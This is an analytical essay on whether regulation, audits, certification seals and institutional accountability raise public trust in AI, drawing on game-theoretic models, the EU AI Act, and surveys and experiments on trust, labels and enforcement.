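| Safe | Enforces | Sales − *s* | *B* − *c* |
| Safe | Does not enforce | Sales − *s* | *B* |
| Unsafe | Enforces | Sales − *u* | *B* − *c* − *v* + *R* |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | Sales | *B* |

Without a reward, the regulator always earns more by doing nothing, because it receives *B* either way. Heavier fines for creators do not help, since they do not affect the regulator's earnings. Creators therefore ignore the safety rules. Users avoid AI if unsafe systems harm them, but accept unsafe systems that are still somewhat useful.

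Alalawi and colleagues consider two alternative remedies. If the government rewards regulators for catching violators, some will enforce the rules, but this may not last, because regulators who earn money only from catching violators lose income as violations fall. In one set of simulations, *R* − *v* was 1.5 and *c* was 0.5. With these values, if every user trusts AI, enforcement is profitable only while more than a third of creators are breaking the rules. Once fewer do, regulators stop enforcing, more creators break the rules, and the cycle starts again.

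Users can break this cycle by checking the regulator's record and refusing to use AI when the record is bad. A lazy regulator then loses its funding. Let *x* be the share of users who trust AI on this condition, while the rest never use it, and let *y* be the share of creators who follow the rules. Enforcement pays if

*Bx* + (*R* − *v*)*x*(1 − *y*) > *c*

*Bx* is the funding that a regulator keeps only if it does its job. The rest of the left side is the net reward for catching violators, which disappears when everyone complies.

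Suppose *B* is 4, as in the paper's simulations, and all creators comply. If enforcement costs 0.5, it is worthwhile as long as more than one user in eight trusts conditionally. If it costs 5, it is not worthwhile even if all of them do. Similarly, in the simulations, trust and safe development could spread together when enforcement costs were low, but conditional trust was not enough when they were high. Conditional trust could then leave users worse off, because they gave up imperfect systems that would still have been somewhat useful.

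The model explains why a regulator's record should be public, but it fits deployers only partly. An employer that buys hiring software is a user in the model's sense, while the applicants, who bear much of the risk, don't decide whether it is used. The employer may lose little if the tool wrongly rejects older applicants, so it has less reason to avoid the tool when the regulator is lazy. The model also assumes that users know the regulator's record in advance. In New York City, that record became clear only after the State Comptroller's audit. Voters and legislators could respond to a bad record in the users' place by changing the regulator's leadership or budget, but a budget cut could also make the regulator less able to improve.

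*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user might check every result until a creator has behaved well several times, and only occasionally afterwards. Someone who checks the first three of 100 uses and a random tenth of the rest would make about 13 checks instead of 100. The paper finds that safe systems become widespread when the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checking isn't too burdensome for users. If nobody checks, only the penalty restrains creators. For hiring tools, an inspector would have to do this occasional checking for applicants.

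### What a passed audit is worth

Even a public record can create unwarranted trust, because the number of audits does not show how good they were. Suppose 800 hiring tools are sound and 200 are unsound. A lenient audit passes 98% of the sound tools and 90% of the unsound ones. A strict audit passes 95% of the sound tools and 20% of the unsound ones.

| | Lenient audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
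| Sound tools that pass | 784 | 760 |
| Unsound tools that pass | 180 | 40 |
| All tools that pass | 964 | 800 |
| Chance that a passed tool is sound | 81% | 95% |

Before any audit, an applicant should be 80% confident that a tool is sound. A seal from the lenient auditor should raise her confidence to about 81%, and a seal from the strict auditor should raise it to 95%. If the lenient auditor's seal makes her 95% confident, about 14 of the 15 percentage points she gained are unwarranted, since almost one in five tools with that seal is unsound.

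The lenient auditor could truthfully advertise that it approves 98% of sound tools, a higher share than the strict auditor approves. That figure is almost useless without the share of unsound tools it also approves. An oversight body could estimate that share by secretly submitting tools with known faults and counting how many the auditor approved.

Auditors should also publish how many tools they fail. Someone who knows that the lenient audit passed 964 of the 1,000 tools, and that only 800 are sound, can work out that at most 83% of the passed tools are sound, even without knowing how the auditor tested them. Failing the lenient audit is more informative than passing it. Of the 36 tools that fail, 20 are unsound, so a failure raises the chance that a tool is unsound from 20% to 56%.

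### Seals and self-certification

If any provider can award itself a seal, and all of them do, the seal doesn't help applicants tell sound tools from unsound ones. An applicant who was 80% confident that a tool was sound should still be 80% confident after seeing the seal. A voluntary seal can even be a reason for less confidence if providers of unsound tools are keener to get one. If 90% of them display it but only 60% of providers of sound tools do, the chance that a tool with the seal is sound falls from 80% to 73%.

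Privacy seals on websites have invited unwarranted trust. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements had some value as a sign of trustworthiness.

Self-certification works better when false declarations carry heavy penalties. Under the AI Act, for example, providers that assess their own hiring tools will have to attach the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU law. The mark will be more reliable if national authorities regularly test marked tools and punish false declarations, because without such tests careless providers will have the same mark as careful ones.

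Outside auditors are not automatically stricter. Laux and colleagues point out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have let providers choose and pay the "notified bodies" that certify some high-risk systems. In the example above, the strict auditor fails 200 of its 1,000 clients and the lenient one only 36. If clients can choose, the lenient auditor will probably get more business, and its seal will become more familiar. When deployers can also withhold unfavourable audits, as in New York, the published ones are even weaker evidence.

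Knowles and Richards would accept much of this. They count a certificate as good facework only if a genuine audit backs it, and they consider self-certification too weak a basis for public trust. But a company with a lenient auditor can claim that its certificate is rigorous as confidently as one with a strict auditor, and the public usually can't tell which claim is true.

### Organised distrust

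Oversight could instead start from the assumption that overseers will fail. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) builds on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's paradox of democracy, which is that citizens can trust a democratic government partly because its elections, courts and divided powers are designed on the assumption that officials may be untrustworthy.

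Laux applies this to people who oversee AI. Some of them can change a decision before it takes effect, as a loan reviewer can, while others, such as auditors and appeal bodies, correct it afterwards. Both groups may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives. He proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

- **Justification:** overseers need proven competence, ideally tested in experiments.
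- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they depend less on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, because one may be biased or corrupt.
- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body controls everything, and such bodies can check one another.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal or sue, and overseers may be liable for their failures.
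- **Transparency:** the public can find out whether human involvement is real and how well it works.

A bank that adopted these principles might apply justification by adding a few files with known mistakes to the reviewer's pile. If she has two minutes per file and misses most of the mistakes, the bank can no longer present her as a safeguard. Periodical mandates would stop the bank from keeping a friendly auditor indefinitely, but each new auditor would have to learn how the bank works. Laux accepts that the principles can conflict in this way.

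His proposal overlaps with that of Knowles and Richards, who also prefer checks and balances to relying on the goodwill of powerful people. They differ more over the goal. Knowles and Richards argue that trying to earn public trust forces organisations to become more trustworthy, while Laux and colleagues warn that organisations may find ways to win trust without deserving it. For example, a deployer could add a human overseer, and people might trust the system more even if the overseer has little effect on decisions.

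The audit example supports that warning. A regulator that judges its success by public trust may be satisfied with the lenient audit if its seal reassures people as much as the strict audit's does. It would notice the difference if it checked for unsound tools among those that passed. Organised distrust is therefore the safer starting point for designing oversight.

Someone has to oversee the overseers, and each added layer takes money and time. Visible suspicion might also frighten people away from good systems. Bashir and colleagues' model suggests that occasional checks can be enough if the penalties are high. Laux does not want citizens themselves to distrust their institutions, but *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats some distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy.

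### Acceptable risk and the AI Act

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned practices whose risks were "unacceptable" and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable".

Suppose a city buys software to select benefit claims for investigation. The provider's engineers estimate that it will wrongly flag 2% of honest claimants, and they judge this acceptable. Their estimate may be correct, but deciding what error rate is acceptable is a value judgement, and the families under investigation had no part in it. The error rate could also be much higher if the city later uses the software on different claimants. Laux and colleagues therefore describe trustworthiness as something that institutions must keep establishing through controls, communication and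 accountability. They consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale.

They also note that research links trust in regulators with people's willingness to accept a technology's risks, but has not established which causes the other. If trust leads to acceptance, the public must already trust the AI Act before it can make AI's risks seem acceptable. If acceptance leads to trust, people's experience of AI may matter more than any certificate.

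The University of Sydney's *Time for Trust?* criticizes policy debates for often reducing "trust in AI" to meeting technical standards. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) reports criticism that the Act's focus on risk neglects ethical and relational factors, which matter particularly in health care. A patient may want to know that her doctor will take her side if the software is wrong, which a conformity assessment cannot establish.

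The charge is only partly fair to the law as adopted. Like the proposal, the Act requires providers to judge whether remaining risks are acceptable and to repeat that assessment throughout a system's life. The final text added a right to complain to the market surveillance authority, a right to an explanation, and a requirement that public deployers assess effects on fundamental rights. These additions give people outside the provider more opportunities to question its judgement, but they do not give claimants a say in whether 2% is acceptable.

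Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, offer a more fundamental defence, arguing that people who cannot assess every system themselves need "proxies of trustworthiness". The Act supplies these through requirements that depend on a system's risk, and divides the work of checking among providers, deployers and public authorities. On this reading, trustworthiness belongs to the whole environment, so trust does not have to depend only on one product's label. Ho and Caals add that the usual proxies are inadequate when companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision or in real-world conditions, where trust requires more participation from those involved.

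This is a good reply to the demand that people judge systems for themselves, but it does not address the worry about quality, because a proxy is useful only if unsound systems often fail to obtain it. Both audits in the example divide the work between experts and the public in the same way, yet the strict one is a valuable proxy and the lenient one is nearly worthless.

### The fiduciary account

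All of these proposals put a regulator or auditor between the public and the deployer. In *Fiduciary Responsibility*, Harper and Weber (2023) focus instead on the deployer's own conduct. They rely on the recreancy theorem, a sociological theory of why people support risky technologies. "Recreancy" means an institution's failure to do what society depends on it to do.

According to this theory, people are more likely to accept a technology if the technology and the institution using it are technically competent, the technology helps with a problem of public concern, and the institution fulfils its "fiduciary responsibility". By this, Harper and Weber mean that the institution designs and uses its system with integrity, and that the system works as intended, without misuse or disproportionate harm to particular groups. This is looser than the legal meaning, which requires a fiduciary to put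 someone else's interests first.

Harper and Weber's main example is the Los Angeles Police Department, which used software to predict where crime would occur and who might be involved. They argue that the department failed in its fiduciary responsibility. A police force could predict burglaries accurately and still lose the public's trust if its patrols kept stopping the same innocent residents. The department ended one predictive programme in 2019 and another in 2020.

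The account explains why a technically sound audit may not win people's trust, since they also want to know whose interests the deployer serves. But Harper and Weber define fiduciary responsibility partly by how the public perceives an institution's integrity, and a deployer can appear honest when it isn't. The account also fits a police force or a benefits agency better than a private employer, because residents can reasonably expect the police to act for them, while an employer screens applicants for its own benefit.

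Harper and Weber want deployers to open more of the process to the public, especially how they interpret a prediction and what they do next. For example, a police force can publish how many people its officers stopped because of a prediction, and how many of them had done nothing wrong. People can understand these figures without understanding the algorithm, so publishing them need not conflict with the view of Knowles and Richards, who think that public explanations of a system's inner workings erode trust.

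## What surveys and experiments show about institutions and trust in AI

If Knowles and Richards are right, people who believe that laws and regulators keep AI in check should trust it more than people who don't, and stronger or more visible oversight should raise trust. Surveys can test the first prediction. Testing the second requires an experiment, or at least measurements before and after a change, and researchers have done much less of that. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4%, or about 31 studies, used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different information and compare their answers.

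### A survey of 47 countries

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), supports the claim about beliefs. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran it, with partial funding from the consultancy KPMG. The team randomly assigned each person questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in human resources or AI in health care. To measure trust, it asked how willing people were to rely on such systems and share information with them, and whether they thought the systems were accurate, safe and ethical.

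The team then used structural equation modelling, which combines answers to related questions into a few factors and estimates how strongly each factor is related to an outcome when the others are held constant.

| Factor | What it combines | Weight for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient; confidence in governments, companies, universities and health bodies to use AI in the public's interest | .62 |
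| Benefits | How far people expect AI to bring various benefits | .23 |
| AI literacy | Self-rated knowledge and skill, training, and a short test of which common technologies use AI | .11 |
| Risks | How much people worry about various risks | −.08 |

The weights are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. Someone whose confidence in institutions is one standard deviation above average is typically more confident than about 84% of people. The model predicts that this person's trust will be 0.62 standard deviations higher than that of someone with average confidence who expects the same benefits from AI, knows as much about it and has the same worries. If trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, the difference would be about 0.9 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected benefits would add about 0.3 points,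 and the same increase in AI literacy would add about 0.15.

The institutional factor mixes confidence in the rules with confidence in the organisations that use AI, which Knowles and Richards want to keep apart. But Gillespie and colleagues also publish simple correlations, and these allow a rough separation. Belief in safeguards correlates with trust at .67, confidence in organisations correlates with trust at .54, and the two correlate with each other at .51. In a regression with only these two predictors, the weight for safeguards is

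(.67 − .54 × .51) / (1 − .51²) ≈ .53

The same calculation gives about .27 for confidence in organisations, so belief in the rules predicts trust about twice as strongly as belief in the companies and agencies that have to follow them. The calculation leaves out benefits, literacy and risks, and unlike the full model, it does not correct for measurement error. Still, the result is what Knowles and Richards would expect.

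### What "adequate regulation" measured

The model measures AI literacy, not explanations, so comparing .62 with .11 does not show that institutions matter nearly six times as much as explanations. A software engineer can score highly on AI literacy without learning why a bank refused her a loan, and the bank can give a clear explanation to a customer who knows nothing about AI.

The data were also collected only once, so they cannot establish causes. Gillespie and colleagues warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", although they call the four factors "drivers" and say they "influence" trust. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year without trouble may conclude that the rules must be good enough, in which case her trust would explain her view of regulation.

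Some of the correlation probably comes from the questionnaire itself. It measured belief in safeguards with four statements. Three are about whether regulation, law and governance processes are adequate. The fourth is that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is very close to trusting it. The study's four factors together account for 79% of the variation in trust. That is very high for a study of attitudes and may partly reflect this overlap.

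More puzzlingly, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% on average agreed that the rules were sufficient. Even if all of the 17% who knew of one agreed, 60% of those who agreed (26 of the 43 percentage points) knew of none.

The share of people who called the rules adequate was 73% in India and 70% in Nigeria, but 23% in Finland and New Zealand. India was also the only country where fewer than half of people thought AI needed regulation. Most people thought there was already too much regulation in only four countries, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. High earners were likewise much more likely than low earners to call the rules adequate (69% against 28%) and less likely to think AI needed any. Many of these people may have meant by "adequate" that AI needs no more rules, which is a favourable opinion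 of AI more than of its regulators.

Nigerian lawyers have a much lower opinion of their country's rules than the Nigerian public does. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, interviewed 27 lawyers through an online questionnaire and held a focus group with seven more. The lawyers worried about the lack of an enforceable legal framework and had limited confidence in the institutions that would enforce it. They are a small, self-selected group, since about 400 people received the interview invitation. Nigeria does have a data protection law, and a large bank was fined under it in 2024.

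Knowles and Richards could reasonably reply that their theory does not require anybody to know the AI Act. They use institutional trust to mean roughly a vague sense that somebody is in charge, and the survey may have measured that well. But if that sense can be strong where enforcement is weak, the .62 gives no reason to expect that better enforcement would strengthen it. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between EU countries and other advanced economies in how adequate people considered the rules. This is only a weak test of the AI Act, because they collected the data before its first obligations began to apply in February 2025.

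Changes over time are a slightly better test than one survey, and they give the theory little support. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. The average rating of the safeguards stayed at 4.0, so something other than people's opinion of them must have lowered trust. South Koreans became much more satisfied with the safeguards (from 3.4 to 4.0) but no more willing to rely on AI. Across the 17 countries, changes in the two published averages had a correlation of about .3, which could easily be chance with so few countries.

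### People who may like AI because they distrust institutions

People could also welcome AI because they think officials, judges or managers are corrupt and hope a machine would treat them better. *Conditional Values* calls this the "substitution pathway" and contrasts it with a "stewardship pathway", in which people accept AI because they trust institutions to control it. Some evidence supports substitution. Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar found in 2024 that people who distrusted other humans tended to trust AI more to moderate online content.

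*Conditional Values*, by Flanders and Nungsari, uses early data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who gave an opinion, about 57% said good. The best predictor of their answer was whether they thought science and technology in general make the world better. Given one person with a favourable view of AI and one with an unfavourable view, the paper's statistical model identified the favourable one about 77% of the time. Without the question about science, it still did so about 75% of the time, so no single belief explains very much.

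The study then sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinion of AI. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, was secular, liberal about private life and less confident than average in institutions. A group that trusted institutions and joined many civic organisations was less favourable, at 56%. The gap between these two groups is consistent with substitution, but within the more favourable group, members with more confidence in institutions tended to like AI more. The groups also depended on how the computer drew them, and differences between them accounted for less than 1% of the variation in opinions. Flanders and Nungsari say their data cannot identify either pathway, because nobody asked people whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution. People were also asked for their opinion of AI in general, not whether they trusted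 the systems that judge them.

A survey about governments' use of AI is more directly relevant to trust in deployers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people in 2025 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% expected better-tailored services, but only 35% expected fair treatment and 32% expected the agencies to protect personal information. On average, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six.

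People who trusted their government were more optimistic, as were those who thought it would regulate new technologies appropriately. But countries with high trust in government were not consistently more optimistic than countries with low trust. In Norway, for example, more than 40% of people had little confidence in the government's use of AI. Both findings can hold because a trusting Norwegian may be more optimistic than her suspicious neighbour while Norwegians as a whole remain sceptical. A government that people generally trust therefore cannot assume they will also trust its use of AI.

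Trust in institutions may also raise trust in some AI products more than others. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compared Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with their trust in ChatGPT. DeepSeek's advantage was larger among users who trusted institutions more. They may have trusted DeepSeek more because their own institutions could control it. A general feeling that somebody was keeping AI under control might have raised their trust in both chatbots.

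### Wanting regulation without trusting the regulator

Large majorities want governments to regulate AI, but that does not show that regulation would make them trust AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposals whose features varied at random, to work out how much each feature affected the choice. One proposal might put safety first and leave enforcement to governments working together, while another might put innovation first and let technology companies regulate themselves.

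Whether a proposal prioritised safety or innovation affected people's choices most. They chose proposals that prioritised safety about 56% of the time, against 44% for those that prioritised innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but each gap was about a quarter as large. For AI in the workplace, which includes hiring tools, they had no clear preference between governments and companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies.

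The experiment provides causal evidence about which rules people choose, but it did not measure trust in AI. The most relevant finding on institutional trust comes from the ordinary survey questions asked alongside it, where people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to think AI needed regulation. Some people who want a regulator may want one because they trust nobody, and they might not trust the regulator either.

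*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in an earlier American survey. Among 1,099 people surveyed in 2023, those with more trust in government were more supportive of slowing AI development or banning some AI systems. The questions were more specific than Lundgren and Tallberg's, which may explain the difference. Someone who distrusts the government can want AI regulated in general but oppose giving officials the power to ban it.

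Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less supportive of restrictions. If visible oversight did make people trust AI more, it might weaken the political support it depends on. The finding is only a correlation, so this might not happen, but regulators whose budgets depend on public concern have reason to consider it.

Recent polls show that many Americans are concerned about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). Our World in Data (November 2026) compared five surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive opinions of AI in every one. These polls don't show how much of the concern is about weak oversight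 rather than lost jobs or fake videos.

The Pew Research Center's poll *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% did, and the figure ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not. Since so few people know of any law on AI, many of these answers probably reflect what people think of their government in general.

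### Experiments with labels and seals

A certification label is a simple way to tell people that somebody has checked an AI system. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) tested one on 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and sex. Each person picked a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as hiring or approving loans, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that requires an outside audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if those systems had earned the label.

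Before they saw the label, people gave the low-stakes systems an average trust rating of 67 and the high-stakes systems 49. The label raised trust in both, especially the high-stakes ones. This result is encouraging for hiring and lending, but the study had no control group. The same people gave both ratings in one 15-minute session, with a description of the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Some may also have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for longer.

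The team also interviewed 12 people, who raised several of the problems with seals that economists and lawyers have described. They wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit, and some feared that a label could lead to "blind trust". Eleven understood the label's security criteria roughly as its designers intended, but only two understood the criteria for "fair user interaction", which cover discrimination. A label could therefore reassure an applicant about fairness even if she didn't know what the auditor had checked.

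Other experiments have been less encouraging. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system, though trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the theory of institutional trust very well, but researchers can only randomly assign who sees a seal, not who trusts its issuer, and people who trust the issuer may also be more trusting in other ways. If the finding holds, seals would reassure only people who already trust the certifier, which would limit what seals can achieve.

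Wording alone seems to have little effect on trust. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), participants read guidelines that described car AI as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Those who read "trustworthy" had about 20% higher odds of giving a more favourable answer on one question, whether such systems avoid abusing the information and advantage they have over their users. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13% lower to 67% higher, so the data fit a small negative effect, no effect or a fairly large positive one. A bigger sample might have detected a modest effect.

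Some researchers explain the mixed results with a "trust tipping point", but they describe it differently. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and less with very good or very bad ones. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), labels raise trust only while a system's trustworthiness is below a threshold. The difference matters to deployers because, if the second version is right, a label could raise trust most in the least trustworthy systems, unless the auditor reliably refuses to certify them.

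People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. In the 47-country survey, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as monitoring, human intervention or clear accountability. Certification by an independent third party was the least popular of the eight options, although 74% still chose it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people wanted verification of an AI system more than anything else but understood verification seals the least. The seals generally did not change their trust. People who tell a pollster that audits would increase their trust are probably saying that they approve of audits.

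### Telling people about safeguards

A label has to fit a lot into a small picture, so a fuller description of the safeguards might work better. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested this in two experiments on Belgian citizens. They randomly assigned people to 12 groups in one experiment and eight in the other. Different groups read that a government AI project complied with the law, followed ethical rules, kept a human in the loop, avoided discrimination or was technically robust.

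The published version, *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (2023), reports that this information had little or no effect on trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy mattered much more. A single paragraph from the government about its own good conduct is a weak treatment, and Knowles and Richards would expect little from it, since they want an outside body with the power to punish. But deployers usually publish this sort of statement.

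Rights that people can use may be more convincing. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in the United Kingdom on AI systems that process immigration visa and parking permit applications. People considered the systems more acceptable and fairer when applicants could appeal. Accuracy, transparency and keeping private companies out had similar benefits. More human involvement usually helped, but for parking permits people preferred to limit the official's discretion, perhaps because they didn't want their permit to depend on who read the application.

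This is some of the best causal evidence that accountability matters to the public, because the researchers varied the right to appeal separately from the other features. But participants compared hypothetical systems side by side, using descriptions that stated whether they could appeal. Someone applying for a real permit might never notice she had that right. People might also value an appeal because they expect the system to make mistakes.

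Bad news about accountability has a clearer effect on trust than good news. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people read about AI that assesses taxes, welfare claims or bail. Trust in government rose among those who read only about the AI's benefits. Others read about the same benefits along with a problem, such as citizens struggling to check the system's work or contest its decisions, or the government coming to depend on it. Their trust and sense of control fell sharply.

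The experiment shows that people care about these problems once someone points them out, but not that they normally think about them. Participants also read the warning without a reply from the government, and almost any unanswered criticism might have lowered their trust somewhat. A fairer test of oversight would add a group who read about the same problem and then about a court or regulator that had fixed it.

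### After scandals and enforcement

Trust in AI can fall quickly after a failure. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said they would be fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% at the end of that year. By April 2018, a few weeks after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, it had risen to 73%, and it was still 71% a year later. There was no control group, and a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in a crash that March, so the rise cannot be attributed to Uber alone. But the timing makes it very likely that the crashes caused most of it.

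Uber's crash seems to have made people more afraid of self-driving cars in general, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, reports 13 experiments on this kind of spillover, with 3,724 participants. They read about a mistake in a public service, made by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about an algorithm's mistake became more doubtful about other algorithms, while those who read about a person's mistake were less inclined to blame other people. The researchers think this is because people see algorithms as all much alike.

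A bank that tests its credit model thoroughly may still lose customers' trust when a competitor's model turns out to discriminate. Careful deployers therefore have a selfish reason to support enforcement against careless ones.

The effect of the Dutch benefits affair is harder to isolate. According to Statistics Netherlands, the share of people who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022. The affair brought down the government in between, but the same period included most of the pandemic, a very long coalition negotiation and a sharp rise in energy prices. Trust was also unusually high in 2020, as it was in many countries at the start of the pandemic. These figures measure trust in parliament, not in algorithms, and many people may have blamed ministers and officials more than the software.

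The closest evidence on the effect of new laws and enforcement comes from data protection. Britain's Information Commissioner asks people each year whether they trust companies with their personal information. The share with high trust rose from 21% in 2017 to 34% in summer 2018, just after the GDPR took effect. This looks like a success for regulation, especially since the rise came only a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

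In a more careful study, *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2021), Paul Bauer and colleagues questioned the same people in Germany before and after the law took effect, and ran an experiment in which some of them read information about it. Neither method showed that the GDPR had increased trust. The law carried large fines and was heavily publicised, so it should have been a favourable case for deterrence-based trust. But in its first weeks nobody had seen a company punished under it, and people may need to see penalties before a law increases their trust.

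Colorado could provide a better test. Researchers could survey people there and in a neighbouring state, such as Utah, before Colorado's new law starts, then ask the same questions after the attorney general's first big case. If trust in hiring software rose by five percentage points in Colorado and three in Utah, the two-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the law and the case, provided that trust would otherwise have changed equally in both states. The researchers would also have to ask whether people had heard of the case, because a penalty can reassure only people who know about it.
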